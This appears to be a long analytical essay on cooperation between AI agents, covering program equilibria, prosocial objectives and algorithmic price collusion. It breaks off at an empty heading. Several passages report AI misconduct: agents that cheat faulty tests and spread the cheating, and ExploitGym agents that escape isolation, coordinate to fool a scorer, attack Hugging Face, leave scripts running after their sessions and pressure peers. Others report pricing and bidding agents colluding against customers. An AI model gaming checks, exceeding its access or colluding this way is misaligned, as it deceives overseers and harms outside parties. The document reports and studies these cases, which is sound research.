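Language models can both read and write programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

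In the main experiment, agents running the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play for them. Each program played a ten-round game and could read its opponent's code while running. The agents then saw each other's code and results and wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player earns a point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses two points when the other player collects one.

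The agents had one of three goals. Plain maximisers were told to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents to do so without deception or exploitation, and deceptive agents to deceive when it helped. GPT-4o then classified what their programs did. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied its logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. The plain maximisers mixed attack and defence. One deceptive agent wrote a Coin Game program that listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each and picked the best move.

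The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the deceptive agents and the plain maximisers, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran replicator dynamics on the average payoffs. In the Coin Game, plain maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

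This is weak evidence for cooperation through checking. Both games lasted ten rounds, so programs could reward and punish each other without reading any code. Code reading was most common in the first version and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents switched to simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of play. The study shows that models can write and understand conditional strategies, but it can't separate the effect of open code from the effect of repeated play.

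### Can agents really check each other?

FairBot's proofs are about short programs, while a modern AI agent is a neural network with billions of parameters. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* acknowledges that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large network's output. Even with short programs, analysing code proved so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). *Math for AI safety* (2026) therefore describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept.

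One reply is that agents can use weaker forms of checking. Simulation requires only the ability to run the opponent, and a measure of how different the agents are doesn't require even that. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. An agent can also submit a short program to act for it, as Kimi-K2 did, so that partners and auditors can read the program without having to inspect the network that wrote it. That works for a decision as simple as the cap game, but it is hard to see how a short program could handle an open-ended negotiation.

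A second objection is that an agent can show one program and run another. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are then those of the original game, which in the cap game means mutual defection. The theorem also covers agents that check each other by testing. If an agent can tell a test from a real interaction, it can pass every test and still defect in the real interaction.

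A platform that runs exactly the programs it has shown to both sides would prevent such a swap, but cooperation would then depend on a trusted third party, much as it does with mediation and contracts. The check does not have to be perfect. In the threshold example, the signal is noisy, but cooperation survives because a less cooperative policy tends to produce a higher number. Duclaux and colleagues also found in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that giving programs more information about each other let equilibria sustain more cooperation.

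Revealing an agent's code can also help its opponents. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret because trading is close to zero-sum, and a rival who could read the code would profit from it. Programs that read code can also be tricked. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and the winner seems to have included such words and defected anyway. A language model that reads code to judge it might be similarly vulnerable. Even o4-mini misjudged about one strategy in eight, though nobody had written those strategies to fool it.

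FairBot is immune to this kind of trick because misleading text doesn't produce a valid proof. It also gives its opponents a reason to be easy to understand, since it defects against programs it can prove nothing about. Critch and colleagues regard this incentive as one of the main attractions of such agents. An agent with secrets to protect could reveal only a measure of difference, which discloses much less than its code. It should reveal nothing in a purely zero-sum game, where the players can't both gain by cooperating.

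## The case for agents that care about others

Contracts and programs such as FairBot can secure only acts that someone can specify beforehand. Some researchers would instead build prosocial agents, which cooperate because their own objectives give weight to the welfare of others. A superrational agent need not care about anyone, and it cooperates only with partners that it expects to reason as it does. A prosocial agent can cooperate with a stranger that runs different software and reasons completely differently, because its motive is to benefit its partner. For the same reason, it may keep cooperating with a partner that it knows will defect.

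### How much an agent has to care

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas et al., 2026) represents concern for others with a single number, λ. Each agent maximises *u* + λ*W*, where *u* is its own payoff and *W* is total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs including its own. At λ = 0 the agent is self-interested. As λ grows, *u* matters less relative to *W*, and the agent comes closer to maximising total welfare alone.

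In the cap game, cooperating lowers Bill's payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, whatever Rose does. Cooperation is therefore the dominant choice for Bill's agent when λ exceeds 1. The table shows how two agents with λ = 2 value the outcomes.

| Value of *u* + 2*W* (Bill's agent, Rose's agent) | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 10, 10 | 6, 9 |
| Bill defects | 9, 6 | 5, 5 |

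More generally, an agent accepts a sacrifice if its own loss is smaller than λ times the gain in the total.

Because *W* includes the agent's own payoff, λ = 1 means that the agent values Rose's points half as much as Bill's. One half is also the similarity *b* needed for cooperation in this game under Kundu and colleagues' model. If Bill's agent cooperates, Bill loses 1 point and Rose gains 2, so a prosocial agent cooperates if it values Rose's gain more than Bill's loss. A superrational agent cooperates if doing so makes it sufficiently more likely that Rose's agent will give Bill 2 points.

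If both agents care enough, both users get 2 instead of 1. Huang and colleagues prove that the same holds in every dilemma where defection is dominant, with each player earning more when all cooperate than at any equilibrium of self-interested agents. They also prove that if self-interested agents can already sustain the outcome with the highest total, adding λ never makes that outcome unstable. Outside social dilemmas, concern for others can make outcomes worse. They cite a 2010 result showing this for some games about choosing routes through a congested network.

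### What a contract leaves out

A self-interested agent will also cooperate under a suitable contract, so the case for building in λ depends on what contracts cannot do. A contract must apply the same rule to all situations it cannot distinguish. If no single combination of actions is best in all of them, the rule will be wrong in at least one. Huang and colleagues call such a group of situations incontractible.

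The main theorem assumes that, whatever contract the designer uses, there is some chance of a situation in which no welfare-maximising combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium. Self-interested agents then fall short of the highest possible expected welfare, even if they always reach their best equilibrium. The shortfall is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest loss from a combination that does not maximise welfare.

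The conclusion follows from the assumption in a few lines, so the important question is when the assumption holds. The paper gives two sufficient conditions: a defection leaves no evidence that the contract can use, or penalties are limited. In the cap game, for example, if no contract can shift Bill's payoff by more than 0.8, he still gains 0.2 by defecting. The assumption fails if a contract can cover every relevant fact, or can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. Economists have disputed how much the incompleteness of contracts matters. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate don't need a contract that describes every event.

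Hidden effort is a typical case. Suppose two firms' agents build software together, and their contract can rule out contributing nothing but cannot verify how hard each agent works. Applying Huang and colleagues' method of adding effort to the cap game gives these payoffs once the contract has enforced cooperation:

| Payoffs (Bill, Rose) | Rose: high effort | Rose: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bill: high effort | 1.83, 1.83 | 1.58, 2.00 |
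| Bill: low effort | 2.00, 1.58 | 1.50, 1.50 |

The total is highest when both work hard. But if Rose works hard, Bill gains 1/6 by slacking, which lowers the total by only 1/12, so his agent will work hard only if λ exceeds 2, twice the level the original dilemma required. An agent that cares this much would also give up 2 of Bill's points to give Rose slightly more than 3, which Bill might not want. Huang and colleagues accept that maximising the total can produce unfair results, and they tested only games in which the outcome with the highest total is also fair.

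The example also shows that a loss the contract cannot remove may be small. If one agent works hard and the other slacks, neither gains by changing its effort, and the total is 3.58 instead of 3.67.

### Experiments with contracts and prosocial instructions

Huang and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B) in one-shot games with hidden effort. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's total, and gave the rest neither instruction. In the contract conditions, agents first negotiated an agreement, which was either left unenforced or turned into a program that could impose fines, move payments or override actions. The table shows the percentage of Prisoner's Dilemmas that ended in the best joint outcome, averaged over the models.

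| | Own payoff | No instruction | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced contract | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Even with an enforced contract, the selfish agents reached the best outcome about 60 percentage points less often than the prosocial ones. Without hidden effort, the gap was 16 points and not statistically significant, which fits the theory that the gap comes from what contracts cannot cover. This measure is strict because it counts even one slacking agent as a complete failure. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of the payoff that prosocial agents earned without a contract.

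The prosocial agents were told to maximise the same quantity that the experiment measured, so their scores in the right-hand column show mainly that models can follow such an instruction. The experiment did not test moderate values of λ.

In the middle column, agents with no instruction about their goals did almost as well as prosocial agents once they had an agreement, whether or not anyone enforced it. This complicates the case for prosocial training. An example prompt from the unenforced condition told agents to honour their commitment, which probably explains part of this result, but these models still seem to keep agreements that a strictly self-interested agent would break.

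Most of the five models looked self-interested when they had no agreement. Huang and colleagues estimated each model's λ from its choices in games without contracts or hidden effort. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma and Grok. It was about 4 for GPT-4o, the oldest model and the only one that does not reason before answering, though the data gave no clear upper limit for that estimate.

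They also ran a longer experiment based on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, so the agents can each take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

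Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's catch by about 120 tons and made the fish stock last about four months longer. The maximum catch over twelve months is 600 tons with steady regrowth. Unenforced contracts added only about 30 tons. With steady regrowth, enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons because agents set limits far too low and rarely revised them. An ideal contract was possible in that version, so the loss came from poor drafting rather than the limits that the theorem describes.

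### When almost sharing a goal is not enough

Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality game, a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, is a harder test for this view. Its two agents care mostly about overall quality, which is all the public wants. But whichever agent supplies the weaker part gets a bonus of 4, split if they tie, so they undercut each other from quality 7 down to 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that typical learning algorithms would also end up at 0.

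A larger λ can stop the undercutting. If both agents are at 7 and one drops to 6, that agent loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus, for a net gain of 1. The total falls by 2, because each agent loses 1 in quality and the bonuses still add up to 4. Dropping to 6 is therefore no longer worthwhile when λ exceeds one half, and larger cuts are even less attractive.

But the required λ depends on how finely the agents can adjust quality. If they can move in steps of 0.1, an agent that makes the smallest cut gains 1.9 and lowers the total by only 0.2, so λ must exceed 9.5. If quality can take any value, a small enough cut is worthwhile at every finite λ, so the agents would have to ignore their own bonuses completely.

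A larger λ also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If both agents supply quality 0 and one improves its part alone, overall quality stays at 0 and that agent loses its half of the bonus. It therefore has no reason to improve alone, however much it cares about the total. In the cap game, by contrast, one cooperator always raises the total. Prosocial agents that start at quality 0 in the quality game need a way to improve together, and one way is for each to consider what would happen if both improved.

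### "What if everybody did that?"

Philosophers and psychologists call this way of judging an action universalisation. People use it in moral judgment, and the Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) reports that even young children's judgments are consistent with it.

An agent following Roemer's Kantian rule also imagines that everyone acts as it does. Unlike a superrational agent, such a universalising agent does this even if it knows the others won't. Economists call a partly universalising agent *homo moralis*. It gives weight 1 − κ to the payoff it actually expects and weight κ to the payoff it would get if its partner used the same strategy. Both are its own payoffs, so it need not care about its partner.

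In the cap game, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against the partner the agent expects, but cooperating earns 1 more against an imagined partner that makes the same choice as the agent. The agent therefore cooperates when κ, the weight it puts on the imagined partner, exceeds one half. At κ = 0.6, it values cooperating with a known defector at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting at 1, so it cooperates and gets 0. A superrational agent would defect against the same partner and get 1.

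Piatti and colleagues tested universalisation as a prompt in 2024. Without it, the shared resource collapsed within a month or two with most of their fifteen models. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained it for all twelve months in 53% of runs. They then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, this sentence helped groups last four months longer and each agent collect 29 more units.

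Moral reasoning may not have produced this gain, because the added sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, which many of them could not work out. In separate tests, models that were better at calculating the limit also sustained the resource for longer. A far-sighted selfish agent also has some reason to preserve the fish.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), supports this more modest interpretation. Large models sustained the fishery with or without the extra sentence, while smaller models failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models led weaker ones to behave more sustainably. The replication used only three runs per setting.

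Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to universalise in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Before training, GPT-4o cooperated in almost every game whatever the payoffs, and its estimated κ was only 0.05. It seemed to follow a fixed rule of cooperating rather than work out what would happen if everyone did. Cooperation stayed high whether prompts described the agent as selfish or as Kantian, and neither description made it respond properly to payoffs.

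The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of the model on 400 worked examples each, all Prisoner's Dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees that move. One version learned to maximise its own payoff and the other to follow *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. When the first player had cooperated, the selfish version never cooperated in return, while the moral version did so 89% of the time.

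The moral version's exceptions came mainly from one game, where it returned cooperation only 32% of the time. In that game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Each player was equally likely to move first. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, they would average 50, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. A universalising agent therefore has a reason to defect when moving second, and the moral version had apparently learned some of this reasoning along with the behaviour.

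Its estimated κ rose to 0.41, close to the target. But the selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, even when its stated beliefs made defection the better choice. Training on a small set of examples can evidently produce behavior that the designer did not intend.

Other evidence suggests that designers cannot expect cooperative values to appear as models get better at reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini barely cooperated, except when responding to offers in a bargaining game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that in public goods games, reasoning models' cooperation declined or was inconsistent, while traditional models cooperated steadily. Successful groups tended to reason about the common good, while failing ones tended to optimise for themselves. Models' moral judgments can also be unstable. In a 2026 study that Centre for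 Human Progress cites, some frontier models changed their judgment in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order.

### Exploitation and certification

The main objection to prosocial agents is that selfish partners can exploit them. If Bill's agent has λ = 2 and Rose's has λ = 0, Bill gets 0 and Rose gets 3. Bill's agent has made no mistake by its own standard, since a total of 3 is better than the 2 that mutual defection would produce. But Bill would have got 1 if his own agent had been selfish.

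The users' choice of agents therefore has the same payoffs as the cap game, where choosing a prosocial agent corresponds to cooperating and choosing a selfish one corresponds to defecting. Each user does better with a selfish agent whatever the other user chooses, and competition between agents can eliminate unconditional cooperators in the same way.

One selfish agent can do a lot of damage to a group. Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months. The share of runs in which the fish stock survived fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell by almost half. In some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less, so communication gives a group some protection.

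Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause collapse, so they argue that agents should have to prove that they are cooperative. Before admitting a new agent, a group could inspect its source code or instructions for the prosocial part of its objective. Programs could then check each other for prosociality, much as FairBot and PrudentBot check for other properties. This check could also cover more than a proof about one particular move, because an agent with a certified concern for others has a reason to work hard where nobody can observe its effort and to act well in situations that no contract mentions.

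Such a certificate would be hard to produce. A written instruction is easy to inspect, but it could easily be swapped afterward, and that kind of substitution defeats code checking in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem. Training the concern into a model's weights would make it harder to swap, but nobody can simply read λ off a neural network. The user or the platform would also have to keep uncertified agents out. In the cap game, an agent with λ above 1 wouldn't do this itself, because it prefers to cooperate even with a partner that fails the test, since cooperating still raises the total.

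Certification also does not settle whose welfare the agents should count. *W* covers only the players, so two sellers' agents that care about each other's profits but not their customers might agree to charge more. Centre for Human Progress warns that agents able to bargain with each other could make deals that harm everyone else.

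## The case against AI agents that cooperate with each other by default

A payoff table for the Prisoner's Dilemma lists only what the two players get, but critics of cooperative defaults also ask how cooperation affects other people. Shops are supposed to compete for customers, and bidders for what is on sale, so agents that cooperate well with one another may do so at the expense of customers or sellers. Even Conitzer and Oesterheld, whose research aims to help AI agents cooperate, accept that people do not want them to in some settings, and give price competition as their first example.

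### A high price without an agreement

Suppose Bill and Rose each own a shop, and each has an AI agent that sets a price once. The payoffs of the cap game are now profits. An agent cooperates by charging the high price and defects by undercutting the other.

| Profits (Bill, Rose) | Rose prices high | Rose prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Bill prices high | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill prices low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

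As in the cap game, two self-interested agents earn 1 each and two superrational agents earn 2 each. If customers buy as much as before, the extra 2 points of joint profit are purely a transfer from customers to the sellers. If the high price drives some customers away, customers lose more than the sellers gain. Competition policy is meant to produce mutual defection in this case, although that is the bad outcome in the cap game.

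Superrational agents are an especially awkward case because their collusion leaves little evidence. Human price-fixers usually have to talk, contracts are written down, FairBot's code contains its condition for cooperating, and in a repeated game prices visibly drop after someone undercuts. Two superrational agents can separately decide to charge a high price, and each seller can present that decision as its own commercial judgment. In the model of Kundu and colleagues, a similarity above one half is enough for agents to collude this way. Bill and Rose would not have to know that they use the same AI model, as long as their agents had reason to expect it.

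### What pricing agents do in experiments

Economists were studying this problem before language models could set prices. Much of their work uses Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that identical Q-learning sellers can learn to keep prices above the competitive level.

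Other learning algorithms do this less often. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them in every pairing, including each with a copy of itself, in a market where every customer buys from the cheaper seller. One of the seven, UCB, favours options it has not yet tried much. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 had reached competitive prices after ten million periods. But two copies of UCB kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the maximum.

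Whether LLM agents kept prices high in the same market depended on how Bichler and colleagues set them up. Agents that chose a price every period, after reading a full history that included the rival's prices, kept prices high when competing with copies of themselves. Agents that read only a summary, and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price. An inspector who looked only at the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of the high prices.

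Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers instead. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and the prompts made some patient and others short-sighted by setting how far ahead they should look when maximising profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
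| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. This supports the worry about a whole market sharing one default. Keppo and colleagues cite supporting field evidence from Assad and colleagues, who found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

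These experiments show that AI sellers can raise prices together, but they give little evidence that the sellers do so out of superrationality, which would mean cooperating because they expect to think alike. The short-sighted agents also both ran the same model, yet they priced competitively. The patient agents wrote about avoiding price wars, which is the ordinary self-interested reason for restraint.

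### Bidders that paid less together

Buyers can also cooperate against a seller. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running Gemini Pro bid for a resource such as network capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received a share equal to that bid divided by the sum of all bids. In the two-bidder example, the whole resource was worth 2 to each agent.

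At the Nash equilibrium, both bidders bid 0.5. Each gets half the resource, a share worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each gets the same share and keeps 0.9. In one run the bids fell to 0.1 and 0.2, and over successive runs of ten rounds the agents settled near the outcome with the highest joint payoff. Yao and colleagues call that outcome the social optimum, but their total leaves out the seller's income. If both bids fall from 0.5 to 0.1, that income drops from 1 to 0.2, and the bidders gain the 0.8 that the seller loses.

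The agents learned this from their prompt, which explained that everyone would gain if all the bids fell by the same factor and told them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Agents told to think only about the current round reached the Nash equilibrium. In a second game, where the agents chose quantities, cooperation weakened in the next-to-last round and disappeared in the last. Players who cooperate for fear of retaliation behave this way, whereas a superrational agent would still have a reason to cooperate in the last round.

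People on one side of an auction or market benefit only while those on the other side compete with each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between AI systems, and cooperation between copies of a system could weaken these approaches.

### What the law looks for

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits conspiracies that restrain trade, so a case normally needs some link between the sellers, which shared software can provide. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled on 29 July 2026 in a case where guests accuse casino hotels in Atlantic City of conspiring with a software supplier, Cendyn, to raise room rates. The guests allege that the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into Cendyn's program, Rainmaker, and followed its suggestions as much as 90% of the time. The court said that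 using an algorithm is not necessarily anticompetitive, but it found the allegations plausible because software can help rivals coordinate without speaking to each other. The ruling does not establish that the hotels broke the law.

The US Department of Justice also applies existing antitrust law to pricing software, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's bulletin *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). A department official has urged companies to know what data their pricing tools use and where the outputs go. The department is still pursuing its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and recently reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord.

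In both disputes, investigators can trace the data. Two shops that rent the same general-purpose model and exchange nothing would leave them much less to trace, and neither dispute settles whether a shared model could itself count as a link. Bichler and colleagues don't call their own results "collusion" because of the word's legal meaning. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should watch prices rather than reasoning, since nobody can verify how executives reach their decisions either.

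### Agents that decide alike also err alike

The similarity that gives superrational agents a reason to cooperate also makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. If two agents each misjudge one contract in ten, they will both misjudge the same contract one time in a hundred if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they are exact copies with the same information. A message that talks one copy into a bad deal will probably work on the other. Buying agents from different companies may not solve this. Kundu and colleagues cite studies that found marked similarities between different companies' models, both in their errors and in their weakness to inputs designed to mislead them.

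Mistakes and misconduct can also spread when agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included one wrong test, which a correct program would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running the same model, gpt-5.6-luna.

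When that model worked alone, 7% of agents cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents sent warnings, the cheating rate was 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

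Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. In some teams it started without a planted cheat. A third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, and Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The cheating did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

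Agents could do all of this without being loyal to each other. An agent that sees an accepted cheat may take it as permission, or may just learn from it how to pass. Copying a cheat is also imitation, whereas a superrational agent is supposed to predict what its partner will do. Some models also resist copying. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid notes that in another group's study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

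### Agents that gave up their own tasks

A group of agents caused real damage in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

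OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they worked together to fool the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

Some of the group's research depended on agents willing to put their own tasks at risk. One volunteered for an experiment that might permanently crash its system. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, and the others warned everybody not to repeat the test. Several left scripts that would report on the scorer after their own runs ended, when they could no longer use the answer. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent promised to help and then tried to put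 it off for two hours. Another reminded it of its commitment and argued that the result would save hundreds. The first agent seems to have given in, reasoning that "continuity and fairness says go".

These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers were near the end of their budgets, or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway for having seen the answer illegitimately. The agent that invented the reporting scripts removed its own before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high. At least one agent with a very large budget left agreed to sacrifice its run, but METR could not establish how that ended.

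The agents' belief about disqualification was false. OpenAI had not switched on the check they expected, and they could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours. Hundreds of similar agents shared notes and built elaborate projects based on the same mistake.

Helping others was only one of several motives. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. The classifiers tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several tags, and the investigators did not check the tags carefully.

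The sociologist Or Rubin, quoted in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), hypothesizes that training may have made the agents too agreeable, that they may have absorbed ideas of self-sacrifice from human writing, or that some training may reward a group's success. Superrationality does not explain the clearest cases well, because an agent that ends its run gains nothing from what the others learn. The incident is a stronger argument against building agents to care about other agents, or to obey them readily, than against building them to be superrational. In a commercial setting, the user whose agent volunteered would have been left with an unfinished task.

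### Would self-interested agents be safer?

Self-interested agents also keep prices high if they expect to meet again. Grim trigger sustains the high price in Bill and Rose's market whenever the chance of another round is at least one half, and for shops that reprice daily the chance is far higher. The folk theorem allows many other high-price arrangements. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023) studies Q-learning agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which can be read as a pricing game with two prices. The agents learned to cooperate when cooperation was an equilibrium, and they cooperated more as the reward for cooperation and the weight on future payoffs rose. A self-interested default would therefore leave much of the pricing problem unsolved.

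A self-interested default would still make collusion easier to manage. In Kasberger and colleagues' experiments, algorithms never learned to cooperate when there was no cooperative equilibrium, whereas people sometimes cooperated even then. A regulator can try to change the conditions that sustain collusion, for example by making it harder for rivals to monitor one another. Exact copies that reason superrationally don't need to monitor one another, because they compare only "all price high" with "all price low". Pricing high is better for them whether there are two sellers or fifty, even in a market that opens only once.

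### Cooperation that takes outsiders into account

A designer could instead keep superrational reasoning and change what the agent values. Suppose each seller's agent subtracts *k* times the customers' loss from its own profit. If both price high and customers buy as much as they would at the low price, customers lose 2, so the outcome is worth 2 − 2*k* to each agent. If both price low, the outcome is worth 1 to each. Superrational agents compare only these two outcomes, so they price low when *k* exceeds one half. The same agents still cooperate in the cap game, because nobody outside it loses anything.

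This works only if the agent notices who bears the loss. Yao and colleagues found that fairness among the bidders was central to their agents' reasoning, but the payoffs the agents weighed did not include the seller's lost income.

Instructions alone may also be too weak to prevent collusion. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tried three remedies on sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging sellers for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to that level. Adding a new competitor had the strongest effect. The damages rule resembles *k* because it makes overcharging costly to the seller, but an outside authority has to impose it. Garra describes the evidence as preliminary.

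### What developers tell their models

Developers have begun to write rules for dealings between AIs. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help or collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour such as undermining human oversight. Claude may be courteous to agents it does not work for, but it need not follow their instructions, and it may treat hostile agents with suspicion. The rule on collusion is about safety rather than competition, so it is less clear whether two copies that quietly charge a high price would break it.

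Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, instructions that reach a model through its tools have no authority by default. The messages in the July incident arrived that way, but METR classified 25 of the 100 agents as having joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because the group had divided it up.

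## Do current models cooperate with agents like themselves?

Copies of one model can cooperate or collude superrationally only if they treat their similarity as a reason to expect the same choice. Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models do this by giving nine of them a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the cap game. They told each model to maximise its own points and stated, as a percentage, how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's. Eight models defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity, and six of those switched to full cooperation once the stated similarity was high enough.

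### A similarity score in the prompt

In the first version of the prompt, Kundu and colleagues told each model only that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent. Models interpreted this in at least three ways: as a general likeness in style or values, as the chance that the two answers were correlated, or as the chance that both answers came from the same distribution. The researchers therefore defined similarity as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. In the final prompt, they also reminded each model that the agents were independently maximising their own points and that the other agent saw the same information. Each model chose ten times at each similarity score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points.

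| Model | Behaviour as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Switched gradually, over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Switched from defecting to cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
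| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

The six models that switched reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, although the threshold in the similarity equilibrium is 50%. This may be partly because a percentage doesn't specify what the other agent does when it fails to match. At a score of 40%, Qwen assumed that the other agent would copy it 40% of the time and otherwise defect. Cooperating was then worth 0.8 and defecting 1, and Qwen calculated that cooperating is better above 50%. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku sometimes assumed that an agent that didn't match would do the opposite. On this assumption, cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperating is better only above 75%.

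These thresholds were derived earlier for *b*, the probability that a partner follows a change of strategy, and *m*, the probability that two choices match. At a score of 60%, a model should cooperate if it treats the score as *b* and defect if it treats it as *m*. More reasoning brought at least one model closer to treating the score as *b*. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini defected below 50% and cooperated above it.

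### The reasons the models gave

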